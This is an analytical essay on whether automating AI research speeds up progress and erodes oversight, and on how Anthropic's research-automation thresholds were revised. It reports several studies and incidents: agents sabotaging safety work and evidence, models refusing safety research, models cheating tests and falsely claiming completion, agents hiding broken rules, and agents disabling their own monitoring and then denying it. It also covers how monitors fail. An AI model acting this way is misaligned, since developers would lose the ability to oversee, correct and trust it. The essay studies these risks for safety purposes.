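These estimates concern what would happen once AI does the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the present loop, in which humans still do much of the work, is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that to sustain an acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports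 from AI engineers suggest that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so the loop falls short, although it seems to be getting stronger.

The 15 percent requirement depends on assuming that software efficiency triples every year. One of the estimates they list is a tenfold gain per year from all software improvements combined. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the requirement to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it.

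### Why computing power might hold progress back

The simplest limit on acceleration comes from the work that AI can't do. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it instantly. The rest still takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 1 − *s* of the original time, and the speed-up can't exceed

1/(1 − *s*).

Automating half the work makes research at most twice as fast, and automating 90 percent makes it at most 10 times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If the automated part runs only 10 times as fast as before, automating 90 percent makes research 5.3 times as fast.

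The formula assumes that research needs every task in fixed proportions. In practice, a company with plenty of cheap coding could use it to save on something scarce, say by building a tool that spares researchers some analysis. Tadepalli allows for this with a number σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. His ceiling is

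(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−σ)),

which reduces to the simple limit when σ is 0. At his central value of 0.61, automating half the work allows almost 6 times as much research, and automating 90 percent more than 360 times. These are ceilings that a company would approach only with a practically unlimited supply of AI labour. Still, they show how much the simple limit depends on the assumption that tasks can't stand in for each other.

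Computing power is a harder constraint. Someone has to test new ideas, and the tests need chips, however many AI researchers are waiting to run them. Economists describe this with a formula in which research output depends on computing power for experiments, *K*, and labour, *L*:

*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, increasing one input alone can raise output only so far. If computing power (*K*) and labour (*L*) both start at 1, and labour then grows without limit while computing power stays fixed, output rises towards a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times the original output at ρ = −1, 4 times at −0.5, and 32 times at −0.2. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* puts the last figure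 at about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) reached two conflicting estimates of σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so they measured how far the companies shifted towards it. Their first estimate was 2.58, which means that labour and computing power replace each other easily. For the second, they counted how many experiments close to the size of a frontier model a company could afford. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate fell to about zero, which means that labour can hardly replace them.

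An explosion requires the familiar *r* > 1 if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, it requires improvements to become easier to find as software gets better, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. They can't determine from their data which case holds. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research computing was one third of its training computing in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier experiments a company could run, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which only 10 percent of research and development computing went to final training runs.

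Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which σ equals 1. More labour then always helps, but only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. They put that share at about a third, which divides every estimate of *r* by three. The highest estimate in the table falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

Forethought reduces its estimate for the same reason, but only by a quarter. It argues that the most informative experiments are nearly as large as frontier training runs, and that companies can't run many more of those than they used to because the runs have grown along with the supply of chips. If so, past software progress happened without much growth in the number of useful experiments. This is a fair objection to a cut of two thirds. But if frontier-sized experiments are the ones that matter, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which rules out an explosion, becomes more relevant.

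Another reply is that experiments will come to need less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and could keep doing so. But if the same advance also improves the frontier model, researchers may need correspondingly larger experiments to learn anything about it. The reply is strongest if researchers can predict the results of large runs from small ones. They already do this for some questions, and an automated researcher might find a better method.

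The researchers seem to think computing power matters less than spending suggests. In interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, which Forethought cites, they guessed that with a tenth of the computing power they would make progress 40 percent more slowly. With the weight of two thirds that Ho and Whitfill give computing power, progress would slow by almost 80 percent. But these guesses are about working with fewer chips, and may not tell us much about adding millions of researchers without adding chips.

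### Gradual or sudden

Forethought combines these considerations into a forecast for full automation, which it defines as replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Using its own growth model, it estimates that this would make software progress about 15 times as fast at first. Five AI researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5, which corresponds to about 10 times for software alone. Forethought settles on a median of 8 times and a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

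From there, it simulates progress with a fixed stock of chips until software reaches its physical limits, which it estimates are between 6 and 16 factors of ten away. It gives about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Thirty years of progress in one would need a major change in how AI works. The forecast assumes that the company never pauses for safety checks or to let people understand what is going on, so a careful company would be slower.

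People who expect gradual change doubt that AI's progress on the easy parts of research is good evidence about the rest. At the CSET workshop, some participants argued that AI is automating tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check. Fast progress on those tasks would only make the harder ones a bottleneck sooner. Another possibility raised at the workshop is an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress might then be very fast, but people would remain central to it.

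*State of play of AI progress*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that AI will become reliable at many things that used to work only occasionally, while the software people build with it will face largely the same constraints. On this view, improvement is broad and doesn't accumulate into a single runaway ability.

Progress might also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute, even reducing one's use to zero only doubles the system's overall efficiency. Other improvements have low limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

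Chan and colleagues give the case for sudden change. Like Karnofsky, they think AI may take over AI research before most other work, and they add that AI companies have unmatched data on how this research is done. New software can be used in research immediately, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. As AI takes over more tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work, and tasks that are hard to automate may not stay hard for long. They concede that the evidence on computing power is mixed and that training runs, which can last three months or more, might set a minimum time between generations of models, but they still see a coherent path to explosive AI progress.

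Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, have recently shifted toward earlier dates. One of them moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. But this forecast is about when coding will be automated, and is little guide to how much AI progress would then accelerate.

New evidence may not persuade either side. CSET gives the example of models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. One observer takes this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence, while another blames poor software tools and expects performance to leap once someone fixes them, which should be soon. I think the people who expect gradual change have good reasons to doubt that AI progress will keep accelerating itself for years. Their reasons are weaker against a single speed-up of two or three times,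 because the limits imposed by Amdahl's law or a shortage of chips would often still allow that much.

### How much acceleration the threshold needs

A single speed-up of that size is enough to disrupt safety testing. By the earlier calculation, a month of testing is too slow once software improves about 1.6 times as fast as before. A threefold speed-up, which Forethought treats as dangerous, would probably require AI to automate more than 75 percent of research tasks. By Amdahl's law, if AI automated exactly 75 percent, those tasks would have to run nine times as fast as before to produce a threefold speed-up. Neither speed-up requires *r* to be above 1.

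Suppose that full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, but *r* is only 0.6, so the speed-up starts shrinking immediately. In Forethought's model, with its usual value for duplicated effort and *r* held constant, the first doubling takes 11 days instead of three months, and each later one takes 15 percent longer than the last. The first seven doublings take about four months instead of 21, so a test scheduled for every six months would miss them all. Progress is then still three times as fast as before automation.

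The debate over *r* therefore matters less for the threshold than its prominence suggests. It matters for the most extreme outcomes and for how long the danger would last, but the size of the first jump matters more to a developer deciding whether its current tests still justify light safeguards.

A developer could try to put an upper bound on that jump by showing that its model can't do enough of the work. Under the simple limit, AI that can do less than 38 percent of research can't make it 1.6 times as fast, and AI that can do less than 67 percent can't make it three times as fast. With Tadepalli's value for substitution between tasks, these thresholds drop to 17 and 35 percent. The difference already matters in practice, because the share Anthropic reported for August 2026 was 26 percent, which is between the 17 and 38 percent thresholds for a 1.6-fold speed-up. Both versions ignore the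 help AI gives people with tasks it can't do alone, so a developer should leave a margin below these thresholds.

If acceleration is small, as in the earlier case of a 20 percent speed-up, ordinary testing keeps up with the developer's own use of a model. The argument for the threshold then depends on the risk of theft and of misuse by customers. A thief may gain much more than the developer. A company with thousands of researchers may gain little from a model that does the work of a few hundred, but a state programme with fifty researchers would gain a great deal if it had the chips.

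The argument can also be weak even when acceleration is large. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that improve algorithms from broad abilities that affect the rest of the world. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, for instance if progress in other fields depended on scarce data. The safety margin for cyberattacks might then disappear within months while the margin for biological weapons remained. To rely on this difference, a developer would need to measure each ability separately and more often than its present schedule requires.

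## The second reason: losing oversight of how AI is built

Automating AI research could be dangerous even if it didn't speed up progress. Suppose a developer replaces most of its research staff with AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) and works at the same pace for less money. Its safety tests still finish on time. But the agents now write the training code, generate much of the data, run the experiments and summarise the results for the few people who remain. They therefore shape the next model and also produce most of the evidence about whether it is safe.

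Misaligned agents, which have goals their developer didn't intend, could use this position to influence both the successor and the evidence. An employee directing the agents could do the same. A secret training run used to need a team, any member of which could refuse or report it. An insider with thousands of agents needs far fewer accomplices. Anthropic notes that a company's internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its products, and recommends controls that apply even to the chief executive.

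### When a company depends on its agents

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold for this danger. The paper draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government. A company reaches its Threshold One when AI agents automate most of the company's internal research and engineering. The paper defines this as the point at which giving up AI agents in software research would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

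The definition measures how much a company depends on its agents rather than how fast it progresses. A company that replaced 400 of its 1,000 researchers with agents that do the same amount of work would progress no faster than before. But it would cross the threshold, because it would lose the work of 400 people without the agents and the work of only 300 if it laid off half the remaining staff. If output is proportional to headcount, a company crosses the threshold once agents do more than a third of the work, which is less than "most" suggests. The 26 percent that Anthropic reported for August 2026 is a little below that level, though the two measures aren't equivalent.

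Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They set a separate, possibly higher threshold for rapid self-improvement, which could bring adaptation lag and proliferation. They think AI may never reach this threshold.

They attach two risks to Threshold One. The first is safety sabotage, in which misaligned agents interfere with safety work to conceal their goals. They might plant dangerous goals in training data, falsify experimental results, or fail to report another model's harmful behaviour when the developer relies on them to grade it. The second is unauthorized internal deployment, in which agents use the company's own chips for unapproved work, such as research into escaping its controls. Neither risk requires the company to release a model or a thief to steal one, so tests just before release may come too late.

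Clymer and colleagues make one recommendation for each risk. To prevent sabotage, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their models and why they believe the models are safe. They shouldn't let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. To prevent unauthorized deployment, developers should be able to detect any large misuse of computing power and have a plan for restricting agents or shutting them down. Both the detection and the plan have to work against agents that try to defeat them, unless strong evidence shows the agents are trustworthy. Most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so Clymer and colleagues want developers to start well before the threshold.

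People would struggle to understand the agents' work because there would be so much of it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. Research managers have never read everything their staff write. A random sample is enough to find a common problem, but it would probably miss a single act of sabotage. Lermen adds that people check less carefully after the first few results turn out to be right.

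Developers therefore need AI to do much of the checking. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This is probably the only practical way to review all the logs, but the company then has to trust the model that searches them.

### How the evidence becomes suspect

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic applies this worry to its own safety evidence. By the time AI can automate research, it may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and it may be good at deception. Anthropic says anyone assessing threats from AI should then carefully consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems have manipulated it.

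This undermines an upper bound on a capability from a second direction. In the safety-margin formula, self-improvement makes *e* and *g* harder to estimate but doesn't affect the tested ability, *a*. Now suppose that agents design the test, run it and report the result. The reported ability, *m*, may be lower than what an honest and competent tester would have found. If *b* is the difference, the condition becomes

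*m* + *b* + *e*(*r*) + *g*(*r*) < *T*.

In the earlier example, a model couldn't explain a failed laboratory experiment, even after elicitation. If an agent had deliberately done the elicitation badly, the model would have failed in the same way, and the report might have looked the same. More tests don't reduce *b* if the same agents run them. The model may be as weak as its score suggests, but the developer can no longer show that it is, even if AI is progressing slowly.

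A developer can protect its most important tests by assigning them to people or to an older model that it has good reason to trust. This would remove much of *b* for a biology test. It helps less if agents also trained the model being tested, because they might have trained it to hide an ability from testers.

The evidence can also mislead without any sabotage. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, consider agents with no hidden agenda doing research that people can't judge reliably. They argue that training agents to win human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers don't think to look for. They cite cases in which current models misreport their work. On coding tasks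 that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may become harder as the work gets more difficult.

Agents that are copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, so ten studies by such agents may be worth little more than one. Suppose each study has a one in five chance of missing a dangerous goal in a new model. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all rely on an assumption that has a one in five chance of being wrong, and they miss the goal only when it is wrong, the chance that all ten miss it is still one in five. A developer that treats these studies as independent will be far too confident that the model has no dangerous goal.

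Bowkis and colleagues also describe a chain in which each generation of agents helps assess whether the next is safe. If each assessment had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row were right would be about 60 percent. One mistake could put a misaligned model in charge of the assessments that follow.

Their argument is about whether a model has dangerous goals, which nobody can measure directly. Capability tests are easier to check because a model either solves a problem or doesn't. But setting an upper bound on a model's capabilities also requires judging how well the tests elicit them and which tasks are real prerequisites, and AI agents could get these judgements wrong in ways that people would miss.

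### What tests and incidents show so far

The clearest direct test found no confirmed sabotage of research by models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at a leading AI company. The models had to improve, change or monitor another model, sometimes their own replacement, and could have sabotaged the work by doing it badly. An automated grader flagged some transcripts for sabotage, but people reviewed a subset of these and found only false alarms.

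Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to do safety research, such as work meant to reduce models' autonomy. A company can at least see a refusal, but refusals would still be a serious problem if it had no one else to do the work.

When it could reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36 percent of cases that it might be in a test, and the Opus preview did so in 17 percent. A model would pass if it behaved well only when it suspected a test, or if it waited to misbehave until it was confident of not getting caught. Souly and colleagues acknowledge both problems. All four models also date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the agents companies use now.

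In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents took routine coding instructions as permission to do so, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" and suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in their tasks. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), the company did not consider these its most severe incidents.

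The two incidents show that a developer can lose some of its monitoring to agents that may only have been trying to finish a job. They also show why a developer can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. OpenAI found out about both incidents, and neither shows that the agents had hostile goals.

Monitoring may also be getting less effective in general. Developers commonly have one language model watch another, reading its actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which drew partly on 25 interviews with experts, warned that the foundations of such oversight were likely to erode without intervention. In December, the AI Security Institute published results from its own pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties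 that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than expected.

This finding is about how easily a monitor could catch misbehaviour, not how often models misbehave. It matters for both recommendations at Threshold One because a company that depends on agents will rely heavily on monitors to follow the agents' work and notice misuse of its chips. Together with the OpenAI incidents, it makes loss of oversight a more immediate concern than sabotage, for which the evidence is still mostly hypothetical.

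### Whether automation would help safety research as much

AI that can do research could also do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, describes a plan to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, while finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. Automated AI research makes oversight harder, but it would also help solve that problem if this plan works.

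The best evidence for this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which tested teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents looked for ways to train each failure out of a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and got back a score, then tried again for up to two days. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

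The agents reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't been working towards and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose what to measure and refine the promising methods that agents find.

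The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, in some cases by concealing that they had broken a rule. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but the figure covers only the cheating they detected. The monitor that approved the agents' code was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. Undetected cheating is tolerable in an experiment with small models and hidden test questions, but much riskier if agents are preparing the evidence used to judge a powerful successor.

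Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research much more than alignment research, because success at coding or mathematics is easy to score. The best models solved about 20 percent of the problems on one coding benchmark in 2024 and more than 85 percent by early 2026. An agent can work towards a score like that without anyone checking each step. It is much harder to score whether a model would accept correction or avoid seeking power. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In one set of tests, Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test in only about 1 percent of transcripts, but researchers who examined its internal activity found signs that it recognised this in 29 percent.

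Chen and colleagues show that this difference between the fields isn't absolute, since many alignment failures have usable benchmarks. Parts of capability research are also hard to score, such as deciding which line of work to pursue. But a model that conceals its goals, the most worrying case for Threshold One, could do well on every benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues add that other fields can correct their mistakes through trial and error, whereas one mistake about a powerful misaligned model could be catastrophic.

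If agents could do 90 percent of capability research but only half of safety research, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to tenfold for capability research and twofold for safety research. A developer could give its safety teams more agents and chips, but people would still have to do half of the safety research. To keep safety research from falling behind, the developer would have to hire many more safety researchers or slow down its capability research.

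## How Anthropic has defined the threshold

Anthropic added automated AI research to its frontier safety policy in October 2024 and has changed the definition four times since. Its published reasons for the changes show which parts of the idea are hard to make testable.

### From self-copying to research

The first version of the policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep copies of itself running without human help. A model reached the next safety level if it had an overall success rate of 50 percent on a list of tasks (Anthropic, 2023). The tasks covered basic skills for gathering resources and surviving in the real world, and Anthropic assumed for the tests that nobody would try to stop the model.

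A model that passed the tasks would not have been very dangerous by itself. Anthropic thought it unlikely that such a model could get past even simple security measures to steal its own weights, or survive for long in the real world. There was still a small risk that a stolen copy would spread after someone improved it. The tasks also went out of date, and by October 2024 Anthropic had replaced these "placeholder" tasks with other tests. It acknowledged that, on one reading of its policy, it should have updated the policy's text too.

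In version 2.0, published that month, Anthropic turned replication into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not automatically have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it developed a better sense of the threats. It no longer thought this level of ability called for the next level of safeguards.

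Version 2.0 also introduced the threshold for AI research. Anthropic said it added the threshold because progress might outpace the company's tests and because the threshold might give early warning of AI that can automate research in other fields.

The automated AI research threshold is closer to a plausible harm than the replication threshold was. A self-copying model has to escape, pay for its own chips, and evade attempts to shut it down before it can do any damage. A model can automate AI research inside the company that developed it, using the company's chips and following its instructions.

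For a while, the checkpoint served both purposes. A model reached it by doing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which Anthropic saw as possible steps towards both replication and automated research. If a model couldn't do these tasks, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out the research threshold too. This inference works because a model that can't finish a day's programming can't replace someone whose projects last for weeks. Once a model can do the tasks, the checkpoint no longer rules out the research threshold. METR later measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at least twice the top of the range. A developer with such a model has to judge the research threshold directly, so its exact wording matters much more.

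### One threshold becomes two

In version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher or cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. In version 2.1, published in March 2025, Anthropic split these criteria into separate thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, each with its own safeguards.

Doubling the pace of progress would take a much more capable model than automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Entry-level researchers usually work on questions that someone more senior has chosen. If their jobs made up 30 percent of a company's research, automating all of them would make research at most 1.4 times as fast under Amdahl's law, and the company would still depend on people to decide what to try.

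The two thresholds also correspond to different dangers, mainly the loss of oversight for AI R&D-4 and the speed of research for AI R&D-5. According to the change log of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the threat models for AI R&D-4 mostly involve AI systems that sabotage the company's work from the inside, and they generally don't depend on stolen weights. With a single threshold, Anthropic would have had to treat a model that did a lot of routine research at the usual pace the same as one that doubled the pace.

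AI R&D-4 lasted less than a year as a separate threshold. It is hard to test whether a model can "fully automate" a job, because a model may do most of the job well and fail at a part that short tests leave out. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out this threshold with confidence, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has no threshold for automating the work of entry-level researchers.

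Version 3.0 instead has a separate category for sabotage. It covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and deceive people. A system qualifies if it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely, for example by manipulating its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

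The sabotage category is easier to apply than AI R&D-4 in one respect, because a company can look up what its models have access to and how much it uses them. A model can also fit it without fully automating anyone's job, so the category may apply earlier. Once sabotage had its own category, the threshold for automated research was mainly about speed.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic had put a number on "dramatic acceleration" in version 2.0. A model would reach this level if the company observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth from three parts:

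- The computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year.
- Better algorithms had about the same effect as a further 2.8-fold increase in computing power.
- Improvements made after training had about the same effect as a further 3-fold increase.

These gains multiply, because better algorithms get more out of every chip:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

The threshold was therefore 35², or roughly a 1,000-fold increase in a single year.

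The third figure, for improvements after training, is only an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If those improvements were worth 2-fold a year, average growth would be 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold. At 5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 3,500-fold. The definition in words, two years of progress in one, does not depend on these figures, but checking whether progress has reached that rate requires measuring the same three kinds of growth.

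The calculation also doesn't account for why effective compute grows. Anthropic wanted to define a model's ability to speed up progress, but effective compute also grows faster when companies buy more chips. And the world's most capable model may belong to a competitor that doesn't publish the figures needed for the calculation.

In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the standard of two years of progress in one as the whole definition. It also widened the category to include research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now it tests only AI research, because current AI is probably relatively good at it and the ability is easier to assess than in other fields.

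Anthropic's other reason for starting with AI research is that it alone could speed up all the other threats on the company's list, "and more". The list is help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, and sabotage by AI systems. Cyberattacks aren't on it, so they would have to come under "and more". The claim that AI research could speed up other threats is the closest the current policy comes to the argument about upper bounds. If the claim is right, models may not stay below the weapons thresholds for long once the company crosses the research threshold. But Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely this speedup is or how quickly the other threats would develop.

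### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Readers soon found an ambiguity in version 3.0. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or it could mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic explained that it meant only the rate of improvement, and rewrote the definition in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April. Since then, there have been two ways to meet the threshold:

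- Under the staff-replacement test, Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Under the doubling test, Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

Models could meet the staff-replacement test without speeding up progress. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work at the same pace for $5 billion would meet the test, even though keeping the staff would be cheaper. The cost limit excludes models that could do the work only with an enormous number of attempts, and setting it above the cost of human labour gives some warning before replacement becomes worthwhile. The test is otherwise far more demanding than AI R&D-4, because the models must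 also replace the most senior researchers.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling test with a hypothetical normal year in which computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Automated research mainly improves algorithms. If computing power still grows only 3-fold in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest of the 81-fold growth. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so in this example, doubling the pace of overall progress requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

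Doubling researchers' productivity achieves much less. Suppose AI makes each researcher *G* times as productive, which has the same effect as *G* times as much research effort. In the growth model from the debate on acceleration, λ is the payoff from extra effort, so algorithms improve *G*^λ times as fast. Computing power and algorithms contribute equally in Anthropic's example, and only algorithms speed up, so the overall rate of progress compared with a normal year is

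(1 + *G*^λ)/2.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute if productivity doubles | 27-fold | 16-fold |
| Overall rate compared with a normal year | 1.5 times | 1.26 times |
| Productivity gain needed for 81-fold growth | 3 times | 6 times |

With λ at 0.6, researchers would have to become about six times as productive to double the rate of progress. A shortage of chips for experiments would raise the requirement further. Anthropic notes in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. An engineer's report of getting twice as much done with AI is therefore weak evidence that the company is near this threshold.

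Version 3.1 also changed the baseline, replacing the average rate of progress for 2018 to 2024 with the rate of progress without help from AI. The new baseline separates the effect of automation from the effect of hiring more people or buying more chips, but nobody can observe it once researchers use AI every day. The old baseline could be estimated from past progress, though only roughly.

### When AI only keeps progress going

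The wording of version 3.1 arguably covered a case in which AI makes progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but without any visible acceleration. This would happen if AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate because the easy improvements had run out, but help from AI kept it at the usual rate.

In July 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) changed the threshold so that progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. A smaller change was to the condition about the future. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, but in version 3.4 this has to seem likely.

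Anthropic intends the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and says this has proved difficult to define in practice. Anthropic reasons that if progress is steady or slowing, there may be a strong argument that it will stay that way, as long as whatever is holding it back continues to offset the help from AI.

The argument about upper bounds partly supports this decision. A developer that relies on tests needs *g*, the growth in ability before the next test, to stay within the safety margin, and *g* depends on how fast models actually improve. If AI holds progress at its historical rate, a testing schedule designed for that rate works as well as before, however slow progress would have been without AI.

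But the same argument suggests that a doubling is too high a threshold. By the earlier calculation, a month of testing is too slow once progress reaches about 1.4 times its historical rate. The table applies three versions of the speed test to invented cases. Rates are multiples of the 2018–2024 average, which is assumed to also be the fastest sustained rate without AI.

| Case | Rate without AI | Actual rate | Met in version 2.1? | Met in version 3.1? | Met in version 3.4? | Does a month of testing still fit? |
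|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles progress, which keeps accelerating | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI doubles progress, which then levels off | 1 | 2 | Yes | Arguably | Probably not | No |
| AI exactly offsets a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | No | Arguably | No | Yes |
| AI more than offsets a slowdown | 0.75 | 1.5 | No | Arguably | No | No |
| More chips and AI each add to progress | 1.5 | 2 | Yes | No | No | No |

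In three of the five cases, testing falls behind even though progress doesn't meet the doubling criterion in version 3.4. The case where progress doubles and then levels off is the most important. It involves no lasting feedback loop, so it isn't the recursive self-improvement that Anthropic wants to capture, but a single jump of this size is enough to use up the margin in a developer's tests. AI isn't the main cause in the case with more chips, so leaving that case out of a threshold for automated research is reasonable, though the developer still needs to test faster.

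In addition to using this threshold, Anthropic keeps its tests up to date by publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already covered. It also says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. One candidate would be a threshold at about 1.4 times the historical rate, but Anthropic hasn't added any such thresholds so far.

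Steady progress is also less reassuring when it depends on AI. A company's human research staff changes slowly, so last year's pace is a fair guide to next year's, but AI's contribution can change with each new model. Suppose progress without AI has fallen to half its usual rate, and AI doubles it, restoring the usual rate. If the next model triples it instead, progress rises to 1.5 times the usual rate, which is already too fast for the month-long test. The developer's best estimate of *g* may be the same as before, but the range around it is wider, so an upper bound that covers most of that range has to be higher.

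Version 3.4 is a worse fit for the risk of theft. Suppose again that AI doubles a company's progress, but this only makes up for a slowdown. A state programme that steals the model gets the same help. It may benefit more than the company does, because a programme that starts behind can still make the easy improvements that the leading companies have already made. The company's overall pace therefore gives little indication of how much a thief would gain. Comparing the company's progress with what it would have been without AI is a better guide, though it is harder to estimate.

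Loss of oversight doesn't depend on speed, and Anthropic covers it under its separate sabotage category. Narrowing the doubling test therefore leaves a smaller gap for loss of oversight than for theft.

The change didn't keep Anthropic below the threshold for long, but its timing might look convenient. A company that writes its own threshold can always make it stricter just before reaching it, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for a report on the risks of the company's models.

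### A rate of progress instead of a model

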